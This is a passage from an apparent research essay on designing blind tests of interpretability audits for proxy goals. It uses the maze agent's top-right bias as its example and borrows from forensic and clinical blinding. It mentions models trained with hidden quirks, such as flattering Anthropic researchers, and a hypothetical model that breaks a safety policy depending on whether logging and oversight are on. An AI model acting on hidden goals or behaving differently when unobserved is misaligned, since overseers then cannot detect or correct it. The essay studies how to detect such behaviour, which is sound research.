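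Respondents made good guesses without examining the network, though at least one had already talked to the team about the results and said so. Everyone who described the agent's likely behaviour expected some pull towards the top right. One thought the agent would go there unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. Another expected it to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes and to visit the top-right region first in very large ones. A third predicted that it would wander if the cheese was in the top-left or bottom-right corner.

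One respondent also gave probabilities for separate factors that might make the mouse take the cheese: 90% for a short straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, 73% for few steps between the cheese and the decision square, and 70% for a short straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square. All three factors ended up in the team's final regression. The respondent gave 92% to the number of steps between the cheese and the corner, but the team dropped that factor because its effect changed direction once they included the other features.

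The respondents probably underestimated how often the mouse would reach the cheese, though. The person who gave those figures would have been surprised if the mouse got more than 30% of the cheeses in the quadrants furthest from its training region. Another put a 75% probability on a success rate below a third in the top left and bottom right of very large mazes. The overall rate of 71.4% isn't directly comparable, since it covers mazes of all sizes and many easier positions, but it suggests the network had learned more about cheese than people expected from the training description.

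Predictions about the inside of the network varied much more. The questionnaire asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations, or three activations in the layer where the team worked. Respondents put the probability between 1% and 40%. The single edit to channel 55 was well within the limit and worked some of the time, but the team did not report a success rate that would settle the question. Turner later acknowledged in the comments on the write-up that some questions had no answer yet and that he had included some to avoid revealing the team's findings.

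Other questions depended on the team's own judgment. One respondent gave 80% to the network having a single objective that it plans towards and 15% to several goals that depend on context. Another gave 99% to something weirder than either. The team judged that the network had several goals that depend on context, as shard theory had led them to expect. One of them wrote in a reply to a reader of the write-up, "we looked for “shards”, and (I think) found them". A commenter on the questionnaire had anticipated this difficulty and suggested recording what one would expect both if an assumption held and if it failed, because a wrong prediction on its own is easy to explain away.

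The exercise was much better practice than is usual in the field, but it doesn't show that interpretability can find a proxy. The respondents knew the proxy but didn't have the network, which is the reverse of a blind auditor's position. If anything, their answers show that the internal analysis was hardly needed to name the corner. Someone who knows that the cheese was always in the top right during training, and that it will now move, can guess that the agent will still head for that corner. Any blind rerun with the maze agent would have to be compared with that guess.

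### Later work on the same networks

Turner also used the other networks for a small, partly blind check. He deliberately avoided looking at results from the networks with differently sized cheese regions until he had recorded an 80% probability that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly work in at least 7 of the 14. It worked in every network that went out of its way for cheese, although network 2 was ambiguous because it rarely did so. This was a proper forecast, though too pessimistic, but it tested only whether a known method would transfer. He already knew which object to remove from the maze and what the mouse should do afterwards.

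Network 1, the exception, had learned to go to the corner square and never left its route for cheese, so a cheese vector had no cheese-seeking to remove. It is the purest example of a proxy goal among the 15 networks, yet the method that worked well on the others revealed nothing about its goal.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, returned to the pretrained maze networks with different tools. They first examined the channels one at a time. In the first convolutional layer, some channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none responded specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In a layer of the next block, several channels picked out the area around the mouse, but none picked out the cheese. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the network was ignoring the cheese because of goal misgeneralization, or whether channels that responded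 to cheese would appear only in deeper layers. The second explanation seems more likely, because Mini and colleagues had already found eleven such channels about halfway through their network. An auditor who stopped at the early layers could have reported, with apparently good evidence, that the network ignored the cheese.

Trim and Grayston then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. They had the top-right bias in mind from the start and built mazes to test it. With no cheese in the maze, the network's probability of moving up was above 80%. To distinguish a preference for moving up from a preference for the corner, they built a maze in which moving left brought the mouse closer to its destination, and the network's probability of moving left was 96%. Like the passable-wall test in CoinRun, this test required the researchers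 to have both hypotheses beforehand.

The saliency maps were a less reliable guide than the behaviour. In one maze, the map showed strong activity near the cheese while the mouse moved the opposite way, towards the top-right corner. Someone reading only the map would probably have named the cheese as the goal. Trim and Grayston considered whether the corner was a subgoal that the mouse visits before turning to the cheese. They placed the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese, where the subgoal theory predicted that it would head for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51%, and the combined probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was under 10%. Each of these tests used a single hand-made maze, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the network in general.

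### An analysis from before the failure was known

*Understanding RL Vision* covers a CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues analysed before anyone had reported its failure. They found a coin feature that fed into the network's estimate of success, and a moment when that estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. They treated collecting the coin and completing the level as the same event, which was reasonable because the two always happened together in that game. The shape was next to a wall, as the real coin always was, but this detail stands out only to a reader who already knows about the wall. The comparison with the maze agent is loose, since the two networks differ in design and play different games. The CoinRun network also came from Hilton and colleagues' own training run on the original version of the game,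 and was not one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. In both studies, the researchers found clear internal signs of the object that earned the reward. Only the maze team also looked for a preference for a place, and they already knew which place to look for.

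## Blinding in forensic science and clinical trials

Mini and colleagues already knew the maze agent's proxy when they examined its network. Forensic scientists and medical researchers face a similar problem when the person judging the evidence knows, or thinks they know, the answer. Their usual remedy is blinding, which means withholding specific information from specific people. For example, a fingerprint examiner might not know that the suspect has confessed, and a nurse who decides whether a wound has healed might not know which dressing the patient received. Both fields have also measured how much such information changes people's judgments.

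### What researchers keep from whom

Researchers can keep several facts from several people, so the word "blind" alone says little about how a study was run. In a clinical trial they may blind the patients, the staff who treat them and the assessors who judge the outcome. Patients who know their treatment may expect to feel better or look for other care outside the trial, and staff who know it may give one group more attention. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical technique can reliably correct for these biases afterwards. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) define blinding as being unaware, throughout the trial, of which treatment each patient is getting. They study patients, staff and assessors separately because they consider the common term "double blind" ambiguous.

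Several other safeguards are easy to confuse with blinding:

- Randomization means that chance decides which patient gets which treatment, so the groups don't differ systematically at the start. It works even if everyone then learns who got what.
- Allocation concealment keeps the next assignment from the person who enrols patients. Otherwise a doctor could hold back a frail patient when the next place is in the new-drug group. It ends at enrolment, which is when blinding begins.
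- Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. It limits what they can do later but doesn't hide anything from them.

A study can have any one of these without the others. Turner's questionnaire about the maze agent, for example, was close to preregistration but wasn't blind, because it told respondents the proxy.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

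After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its fingerprint database for a partial print from a plastic bag linked to the attack. Examiners matched the print to one of the 20 candidates the search produced, an American named Brandon Mayfield. Three FBI experts and a court-appointed examiner for the defence confirmed the match, but Spanish police later traced the print to an Algerian man. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* attributes the error partly to the poor quality of the print and partly to the lack of a fully independent, blind re-examination.

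Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, built an experiment around the FBI's wrong fingerprint match in the Madrid case. Five fingerprint experts, with 17 years of experience on average, agreed to be tested within the next 12 months without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers secretly obtained a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real criminal case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert their own old pair, said it was the pair from the Madrid error, and asked for a judgment. The experts were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

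One expert again called the prints a match. Three now called them a definite non-match, and one decided there was too little information to tell.

Five people is a very small sample, and a standard 95% interval for four out of five runs from about 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues reply that even if they had tested 45 more experts and none had changed their mind, four out of 50 would still be a worrying number in criminal justice. That seems fair, but the experiment has another weakness. Each expert saw one pair, always with the misleading story, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds after five years without it. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite later research in which examiners given the same prints a second time sometimes contradicted themselves.

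Slides from a presentation at the National Academies describe a second experiment that addresses the objections that the first sample was small and that few examiners ever hear anything as suggestive as "this is the famous mistake". Dror and Charlton gave six experienced examiners eight sets of prints each, again from the examiners' own past cases, half of them matches and half exclusions. Some sets came with more ordinary case information, such as a confession, and others came without any as a control. The examiners changed 6 of their 48 decisions, and only two of the six examiners were consistent throughout. Changes were most common on difficult comparisons and when the examiner had extra information.

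A rate of 12.5% is much lower than four in five, and probably a better guide to everyday work. The finding about difficult prints also fits earlier experiments by Dror's group, in which an emotional story influenced students' judgments of ambiguous pairs but made little difference to clear ones. An interpretability researcher's decision about whether a blurry activation map "tracks the corner" is more like judging an ambiguous pair than a clear one.

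A court wants the examiner's opinion as separate evidence, to add to the confession and the witnesses. One could defend the experts who changed their minds, because the news that two prints are a known mismatch is highly relevant, and a rational person who wanted only to be right would use it. But if the confession has already shaped the examiner's opinion, the court counts the confession twice. A tracing result has the same weakness when someone offers it as evidence of what a method can find unaided.

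### How laboratories control what examiners know

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features, then sees the suspect's print. If they revise the record afterwards, the original version stays on file. The order matters because an examiner who has just seen a ridge ending in the suspect's clean print may start to see one in the smudged crime-scene print. Examiners receive any case information they need as late as possible, and they are not told anything irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

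Someone other than the examiner has to decide what the examiner needs to know. Some laboratories assign this to a case manager, who reads the whole file, deals with the police and gives the examiner only what the task requires.

An evidence line-up works like an eyewitness line-up. The examiner receives several reference prints without knowing which one is the suspect's. Usually the examiner receives only one reference print, and so can in effect tell whom the police suspect. A line-up removes this hint. It also exposes mistakes, because an examiner who matches the crime-scene print to one of the fillers is certainly wrong.

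In a blind proficiency test, the laboratory secretly adds an invented case with a known answer to an examiner's normal workload. People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, so an open test can overstate their usual performance. Dror and colleagues used a similar design, with old cases instead of invented ones.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients

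Clinical trials provide much larger samples. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

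For each trial they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment seems to help. They then compared the two kinds of assessor:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{unblinded}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{blinded}}}.$$

If this ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is below 1, the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessors. Suppose a blinded assessor counts 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. An unblinded assessor agrees about the controls but counts only 30 failures among the treated. The odds ratio falls to 0.43, so the ROR is 0.64.

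Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found an average of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) estimated that unblinded assessors exaggerated effect sizes by 68%, though the interval runs from 14% to 230%.

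The assessors weren't obviously careless or dishonest. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. The unblinded assessors counted fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, by 18% among controls and 35% among treated patients, so they weren't marking down the control group. Someone checking their work patient by patient would mostly have seen ordinary disagreement.

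Ratios in individual trials varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor, since nobody can predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a particular trial. For the same reason, discounting a published tracing result by a fixed percentage for hindsight wouldn't make sense.

### The conflict with MetaBLIND

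Moustgaard and colleagues reached a different answer in the MetaBLIND study, which covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of a similar question. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials that had blinding with trials that didn't. For blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes, the ROR was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). They also found no average effect of blinding patients or treatment staff, and they didn't find more bias in more subjective outcomes.

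Other comparisons between trials gave results similar to MetaBLIND's for assessor blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, pooled four earlier comparisons that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and also got 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports 1.00 across 858 trials. So the disagreement is mostly between studies in which different assessors judge the same patients and studies that compare separate trials.

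Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that blinding may matter less than most people believe, but they also discuss problems with comparing separate trials, including confounding. Trials with and without blinding differ in other ways. For example, trials with blinded assessors had about three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. But a trial that neglects blinding and is also sloppy elsewhere should look more biased, so this confounding would normally exaggerate the effect of blinding rather than hide it. Adjusting for concealment, missing data and trial size one at a time made little difference.

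Another possible explanation is misclassification. The researchers had to judge from publications who was blinded, and they generally counted a trial that mentioned no blinding as unblinded. If some of those trials did have blinded assessors, the comparison was partly between blinded trials and other blinded trials, which would pull the ratio towards 1.

The results are also imprecise. The intervals from MetaBLIND and from Hróbjartsson and colleagues overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a modest exaggeration of roughly 4% to 14% would fit both. Biases in opposite directions could also produce an average near 1. If unblinded assessors favour the new treatment in some trials and are sceptical of it in others, the results should vary more among unblinded trials, but MetaBLIND had too little information to check this.

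The mix of treatments may also partly explain why the two studies' results differ. Of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed, 15 tested surgery or another procedure. In MetaBLIND's comparison of assessors, about half of the 397 trials tested drugs and only four tested surgery. If assessors have stronger hopes for an operation than for a drug, both results could be correct for the trials they cover.

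Studies with two assessors per patient deserve more weight on the narrower question of whether knowing the treatment changes how people judge the same evidence. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (*The impact of blinding on trial results*, 2023) rate the certainty of comparisons within trials as moderate and of comparisons between trials as low. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (*Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, 2024) report an ROR of 0.69 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes and rate the certainty of that evidence as high. They find smaller effects for poor randomization (0.94) and poor allocation concealment (0.92). Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that trials keep blinding and that others repeat their study.

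It is unclear how much blinding would matter for an interpretability researcher, who works more like a trial's data analyst than a nurse looking at a wound. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect of blinding data analysts is still uncertain.

### Secret signals at LIGO

The closest precedent for planting a fault and asking other people to find it comes from physics. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects faint ripples in space through tiny movements of suspended mirrors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff can imitate a ripple by pushing the mirrors, which tests everything from the instrument to the final analysis. Staff normally mark these injections in the data. But *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a "blind injection challenge"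 with a small number of unmarked injections, "possibly zero". The analysts didn't know whether there were any until they had finished. The best-known case is a later signal nicknamed the Big Dog because it seemed to come from around the constellation Canis Major. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), nearly everyone soon agreed that it was either a real event or a secret injection by a small team sworn to silence. The scientists wrote a polished paper and voted to submit it if a sealed envelope that would identify any injection was empty, but the envelope revealed that the signal had been injected.

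### Counterparts in interpretability

Most of these practices have a fairly direct counterpart in a study where an auditor examines a network for a proxy goal.

| Practice | Counterpart in an interpretability study |
|---|---|
| Linear sequential unmasking | The auditor records a first reading of the network before getting any hints, and keeps every later version |
| Case manager | Someone who knows the answer prepares the materials and removes clues, but doesn't take part in the audit |
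| Evidence line-up | The auditor receives several networks, and only some have the fault |
| Blind proficiency test | A network with a known fault arrives among routine audits |
| Blind injection | Experimenters train a fault into a network on purpose and seal a description of it |
| Blinded outcome assessor | The judge who scores the answers doesn't know which auditor or which tools produced them |
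| Randomization | Chance decides which auditors get which networks and tools |
| Allocation concealment | Whoever recruits auditors can't foresee which network or tools the next one will get |
| Preregistration | The organizers fix the scoring rule before the audit starts |

Sequential unmasking would have been useful in the maze study. The team could have built the cheese vector and recorded the results before anyone mentioned the corner, then built the top-right vector. With that record, readers could see directly which findings depended on the proxy. They now have to work it out from the write-up and its comments.

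A case manager's job would be difficult because ordinary materials can contain clues, such as the label "goal misgeneralization agents" in Turner's questionnaire. File names can reveal as much, and so can a set of levels in which the cheese is always somewhere unusual.

The clinical evidence applies most directly to the judge, who decides whether an auditor's written answer, such as "it likes open corridors near the edge", counts as naming the top-right corner. This is the kind of subjective yes-or-no outcome that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied, and even a small bias could change the result. If ten auditors with the tools and ten without give three correct answers per group, a judge who hopes the tools work could turn the tie into five against three by accepting two borderline answers from the first group. The judge has to know the right answer but doesn't need to know whether the auditor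 used interpretability tools. Hróbjartsson and colleagues took a similar precaution in their own review by blanking out the results in copies of the trial reports, so that the colleagues who rated each trial for possible confounders couldn't see how its assessors had differed.

Blinding patients might have a counterpart for a language model that can recognize when somebody is testing it, but it has no obvious counterpart for a maze-solving network, which has no expectations about the study.

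### Four levels of blinding

Audits also differ in how much the auditor knows about the fault at the start. A scale from 0 to 3 separates the main cases.

| Level | What the auditor knows about the fault | What an auditor of the maze agent would hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The proxy goal and the shift that exposes it | It often heads for the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere |
| 1 | The family of fault | It is drawn to some location |
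| 2 | Only that there is a fault | It pursues something besides the cheese |
| 3 | Not even whether there is a fault | Its designers wanted it to reach the cheese |

The published tracing work on the maze agent is at level 0, where the auditor knows the name of the proxy. At level 1, the auditor knows the proxy's family but not its name, and has to work it out. An auditor who knows that the proxy is a place, for example, can ignore colours, shapes and button preferences. At level 2, the auditor doesn't know the family either, so there are more candidate explanations and more false leads.

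Level 3 adds the possibility that there is nothing to find. An auditor at level 2 knows that the network has a fault, so they can keep looking until they find something, and they are always right to report that a fault exists. If half the networks at level 3 are clean controls (networks without the fault), an auditor who always reports a fault will raise a false alarm half the time. The LIGO challenge was at level 3, since the number of injections might have been zero.

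A study's real level can be lower than its organizers intended. If every network they hand out is faulty, auditors will notice, and a level 3 study becomes a level 2 study. If every fault is a preference for a place, a level 2 study becomes a level 1 study.

The levels also don't measure how easily an auditor could guess a proxy, such as the maze agent's corner, from the training description. They depend only on what the auditor knows, not on the auditor's task. Hilton and colleagues, for example, would be at level 3 with their CoinRun agent, although they weren't looking for a proxy.

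### Comparing two prints and inventing a candidate

A fingerprint examiner compares two prints supplied by someone else and can answer "match", "non-match" or "not enough information". An auditor receives a network and must come up with a candidate goal before comparing anything. Even in the Mayfield case, where the procedure went badly wrong, the FBI's database had produced the 20 candidates, but auditors have no database of possible proxy goals to search.

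Hiding a confession from a fingerprint examiner removes information that the comparison doesn't need, so an unbiased examiner should do equally well with or without it. But an auditor who isn't told the proxy loses the hypothesis that would have guided the choice of inputs, channels and edits, so even an unbiased auditor will usually do worse. The gap between blinded and unblinded auditors could therefore be far larger than any gap in the clinical studies, and most of it might not be due to bias.

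A line-up of goals could help separate the two causes. Suppose auditors who fail a blind test then receive five possible proxies, one of them correct, and have to choose one using the same network and tools. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If they choose correctly much more often than that, the tools can distinguish the right proxy from wrong ones, and the hard part is thinking of it. If they do no better than chance, better hypotheses probably wouldn't have helped. Choosing correctly shouldn't count as identifying the proxy blind, though, because the line-up supplies the candidate, as the police do for a fingerprint examiner.

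The option to answer "not enough information" matters more for auditors than for fingerprint examiners. Some finger left the print, even if nobody can tell whose, but a network may have no goal that a short description captures. The maze agent, which sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the corner, may be an example. An auditor who must name a single proxy for such a network will name one even if none fits.

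## What counts as naming a proxy goal correctly

The result of a blind test depends partly on how exact an answer the judge requires. If an auditor writes that the maze agent "likes the upper part of the maze", which is true, one judge might accept this as naming the top-right corner while another rejects it. If the organizers set the standard only after reading the answers, they can make the same audit a success or a failure.

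### Coarse and fine descriptions of the maze agent

The coarsest descriptions of the maze agent's goal name a single destination, either the cheese or the corner. A finer description is that the mouse seeks the corner unless the cheese is near, and a still finer one replaces "near" with a formula. Mini and colleagues' regressions make it possible to score all these descriptions on the 5,239 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two routes.

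| Description | Mazes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| It seeks the cheese | 71.4% |
| It seeks the top-right corner | 28.6% at most |
| It seeks the corner unless the cheese is near the point where the routes separate | 76.1% |
| It seeks the corner unless the cheese is near the top-right region | 77.5% |
| A weighted rule with three distances | 82.4% |
| A weighted rule with six distances | 84.1% |

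The researchers recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese. It failed to in 28.6% of these mazes, but in some of those failures it didn't reach the corner either, so the figure for the corner is an upper limit.

The two "near" descriptions would probably look the same in an auditor's report, because few people who write "unless the cheese is near" will say what it has to be near, or how near. Mini and colleagues could fit a cut-off to thousands of recorded runs. A judge with only the auditor's sentence would have to choose the cut-off, and that choice could make the description look better or worse.

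How much detail the answer key should require depends on what the answer is for. A designer who learns that the mouse is drawn to the top right knows to test it with the cheese elsewhere, and would soon see the failure. To predict in which mazes the mouse will fail, the designer needs one of the more detailed rules. If the test is whether interpretability can give a useful warning, naming only the corner seems good enough, even though predictions based on that answer are wrong for most mazes.

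Coarser answers are also easier to guess. On the agent's 25-by-25 grid, someone choosing at random would name the right quadrant one time in four, the right 5-by-5 block one time in 25 and the right square one time in 625. Anyone who had read the training description could do much better.

### Why plain accuracy rewards the wrong answer

An auditor who repeats the designers' intention scores 71.4% on plain accuracy, while one who names the proxy scores at most 28.6%, even though only the second has found the fault.

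Including more ordinary mazes would make the problem worse. If all the descriptions were also right about the 4,761 mazes that Mini and colleagues left out of their analysis, "seeks the cheese" would score 85.0% and the rule with three distances 90.8%, shrinking the gap between them from 11 points to about 6. The organizers should leave out mazes where the two goals lead to the same behaviour, or give them little weight, because every entrant gets the same easy marks on them.

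But the 5,239 mazes already exclude most of those, and the intended goal still comes out ahead because the mouse usually gets the cheese. The organizers therefore also need to give extra weight to the mazes where its behaviour departed from the intended goal. Let $w$ be the total weight on mazes where the mouse missed the cheese, and let $a_{\text{miss}}$ and $a_{\text{reach}}$ be a description's accuracy on the mazes where it missed and reached the cheese. The score is

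$$S = w\,a_{\text{miss}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{reach}}.$$

If $w$ is the weight given to mazes in which the mouse missed the cheese, "always reaches the cheese" scores $1-w$ and "never reaches it" scores $w$. Plain accuracy sets $w$ to 0.286, the share of mazes in which the mouse missed. With equal weights both descriptions score 50%, and with any $w$ above one half "never reaches it" scores higher. The weight decides the ranking, so the organizers have to fix it before the audit. Equal weights are a sensible default, because a description can then beat 50% only by distinguishing the mazes in which the mouse reaches the cheese from those in which it misses.

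The published figures don't show how the finer rules would score if the two outcomes, reaching the cheese and missing it, had equal weight, but they do limit the possible scores. The rule that uses three distances gets 17.6% of mazes wrong, or about 922. Its score would be 69% if all these errors were on mazes where the mouse missed the cheese, and 88% if they were all on mazes where it reached the cheese. For the rule that uses the distance from the point where the routes separate, the limits are 58% and 83%. The true scores are probably closer to the lower limits, since a rule fitted for overall accuracy tends to do worse on the rarer outcome.

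### Options, written answers and lists

Multiple choice avoids these calculations and leaves the judge nothing to interpret, but an auditor can pass by elimination, for example by noticing that only one option fits the training description. A good answer can also fail if the options are too coarse. An auditor who has worked out that the mouse weighs the cheese against the corner may have to choose between "cheese" and "corner". Like a line-up of goals, multiple choice also tests only whether the auditor can recognize the proxy.

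Written answers test whether the auditor can come up with the proxy, but they have to be graded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge. The researchers gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as offering only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI auditor examined each model and submitted up to ten predictions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the true description of the behaviour and all the predictions, then returned a 1 or a 0. It was told to give credit only for something that "strongly implies the true quirk".

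In a simpler version of the task, the prompt included examples of the detail required. "The model inserts pro-nuclear energy arguments into unrelated conversations" was specific enough, but "The model is biased" was not. Most disputes would be about answers between these two. "It flatters certain users" is true of the model that favours Anthropic researchers, but it leaves out which users, so two competent judges could easily disagree about whether it counts as correct.

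In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge explanations of another model's behaviour, but found its judgments unreliable. The explanations often named something close to, but not quite the same as, the cause that experiments had identified. Longer explanations also contained more guesses, which raised the chance that one of them would match. The researchers then kept only cases with a single clear trigger, such as a specific phrase, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. These cases were easier to judge, but this restriction would exclude a proxy that depends on two or three distances.

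A correct written answer can also fail because the answer key is incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove odd behaviours their models had before they planted new ones. An auditor who reports one of those has found a real problem but gets no credit.

Allowing ten predictions and counting any hit makes guessing much more rewarding. If each prediction has an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one hit is

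$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

An auditor who knew the 14 behaviours and listed ten of them at random would succeed 71% of the time. The auditors in AuditBench didn't have that list, but the researchers have since released the models and descriptions, so later AI auditors might. The instructions also told auditors to make each prediction as narrow as possible and to submit close to the limit of ten if the evidence allowed. This helps an auditor get a hit under this rule, but a developer who received ten narrow predictions would still have to find out which one was right.

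An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that language models can often guess the cause of a strange behaviour from a description of it. Other researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the causes of four such behaviours in language models. One model, for example, answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses. For every behaviour, each model included the reported cause in its first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

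Whoever wrote those descriptions already knew the causes and may have unintentionally given hints. The guessers were also told which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown proxy has to find the odd behaviour first. Even so, the result is a good reason to count only the auditor's top answer, or to ask for a probability on each answer. Judges rarely mark a good answer wrong because it is part of a list, but they can if the auditor splits the proxy between two entries, such as "prefers the top right" and "ignores distant cheese", and the judge wants both in one.

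### Overlap with the true variables

When researchers know exactly which variables drive a decision, they can score an answer by counting how many of them it names. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained small language models to say yes or no to cases described by ten labelled fields, following a hidden decision rule that used between one and four of them. If $G$ is the set of fields that matter and $P$ the set that the auditor names, then

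$$\text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision falls when the auditor names irrelevant fields, and recall falls when they miss relevant ones. For example, if a model decides whether to break a safety policy based on its level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk, those three fields are the relevant ones.

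| Fields the auditor names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Logging, risk, the user's trust score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All ten fields | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

An auditor who names every field scores almost as well as one who correctly names a single field. Naming every field works even better when the rule uses more fields. With four relevant fields, naming all ten gives an F1 of 0.571, slightly above the 0.567 average of the best method in Zhong and colleagues' main comparison. That method didn't name every field, since its average precision was 81%. But readers couldn't tell that from the F1 scores alone, so it is useful that the researchers also report precision and recall.

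F1 also doesn't measure whether the auditor's claims about each field are correct. "It breaks the policy when logging is on" and "It breaks the policy when logging is off" get the same score, although one is the opposite of the truth. Zhong and colleagues extracted the fields by searching the auditor's text for their names. They removed some bracketed asides, but an unbracketed remark that price doesn't matter would apparently still count as naming price.

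F1 can give a good answer a low score, as in the case of the maze agent. The cheese's distance to the corner square and its distance to the top-right region are almost interchangeable, but if the answer key contains only the first, an auditor who names only the second scores zero.

### Predicting held-out behaviour

Another option is to score the auditor's description by how well it predicts what the system does on cases the auditor hasn't seen. This gives credit for getting the direction and thresholds right, which F1 leaves out, and the score doesn't depend on how the auditor worded the answer. Zhong and colleagues used it as their main score.

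However, a method can predict a network's behavior without explaining it, as an exact copy of the network would. In *Pando*, when the rule used four fields, a simple program that copied the model's answer from the most similar known example was right in 59.0% of cases, compared with 60.8% for the best interpretability method. *Pando* kept the share of yes answers between 40% and 60%, so always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%.

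The same figures show that a good answer can score poorly on this measure. Compared with having no tool, the best method raised an auditor's F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% with four fields, but raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of recovering exact thresholds. An auditor can identify most of the right variables and still predict little better than one who hasn't. For a proxy goal, the variables are usually the more valuable discovery, because designers can use them to decide what to change in the next test.

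### When several goals fit the same behaviour

Several goals may fit everything a system does, and better scoring can't change that. Suppose one auditor writes that the mouse wants to be in the top-right corner, and another writes that it wants cheese and expects to find it there. Both descriptions fit a mouse that runs to the corner. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A goal explains behaviour only in combination with beliefs, so an auditor who changes the goal can restore the fit by changing the beliefs too.

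Some goals are consistent with anything the mouse does. One is "it doesn't care about anything", because if every outcome is equally valuable to the mouse, every move is as good as any other. Another is "it wants to do exactly what its weights make it do".

Descriptions that use ordinary measurable quantities can have the same problem. The three-distance rule is almost as accurate without one of its two distances between the cheese and the point where the routes separate. In the published coefficients, a longer straight-line distance from that point to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese under the three-distance rule, but more likely under the six-distance rule. Mini and colleagues write that the direction of this effect never changed when they refitted the rules, so one of the two coefficients may be a misprint. If both are correct, two descriptions with nearly the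 same accuracy give opposite effects for the same distance.

A practical reply is that a description only has to predict what the system will do under a stated set of interventions. Mini and colleagues show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer walk to the cheese in one, where the mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese. A description based only on straight-line distances can't account for this, however well it does on random mazes. Trim and Grayston's test started the mouse in the corner with the cheese elsewhere. This test can also separate the two auditors' theories, because a mouse that wanted cheese should leave the corner and one that wanted the corner should stay. The description "It doesn't care about anything" makes no prediction in either case, so it gets no credit.

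If two descriptions predict the same behavior under every intervention on the list, the judge should accept both. This is probably enough for safety purposes as long as the list covers the situations that matter, though it doesn't settle which goal the agent really has. The list is the weak point, because if it contained only mazes with the cheese in the top right corner, "seeks the cheese" and "seeks the corner" would both pass. Someone has to choose interventions that separate the proxy from the intended goal. In a test with a planted proxy, that person can use the answer key, but no key exists for a proxy that nobody has discovered yet.

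### Counterfactual prediction as a score

Karvonen and colleagues turned this reply into a scoring method for language models. A counterfactual experiment tests whether changing one thing about an input changes the behaviour. A good explanation should help someone predict the result.

They collected experiments with an automated procedure called CHIVE:

1. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and records 30 responses to each.
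2. A second language model picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. The second model then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
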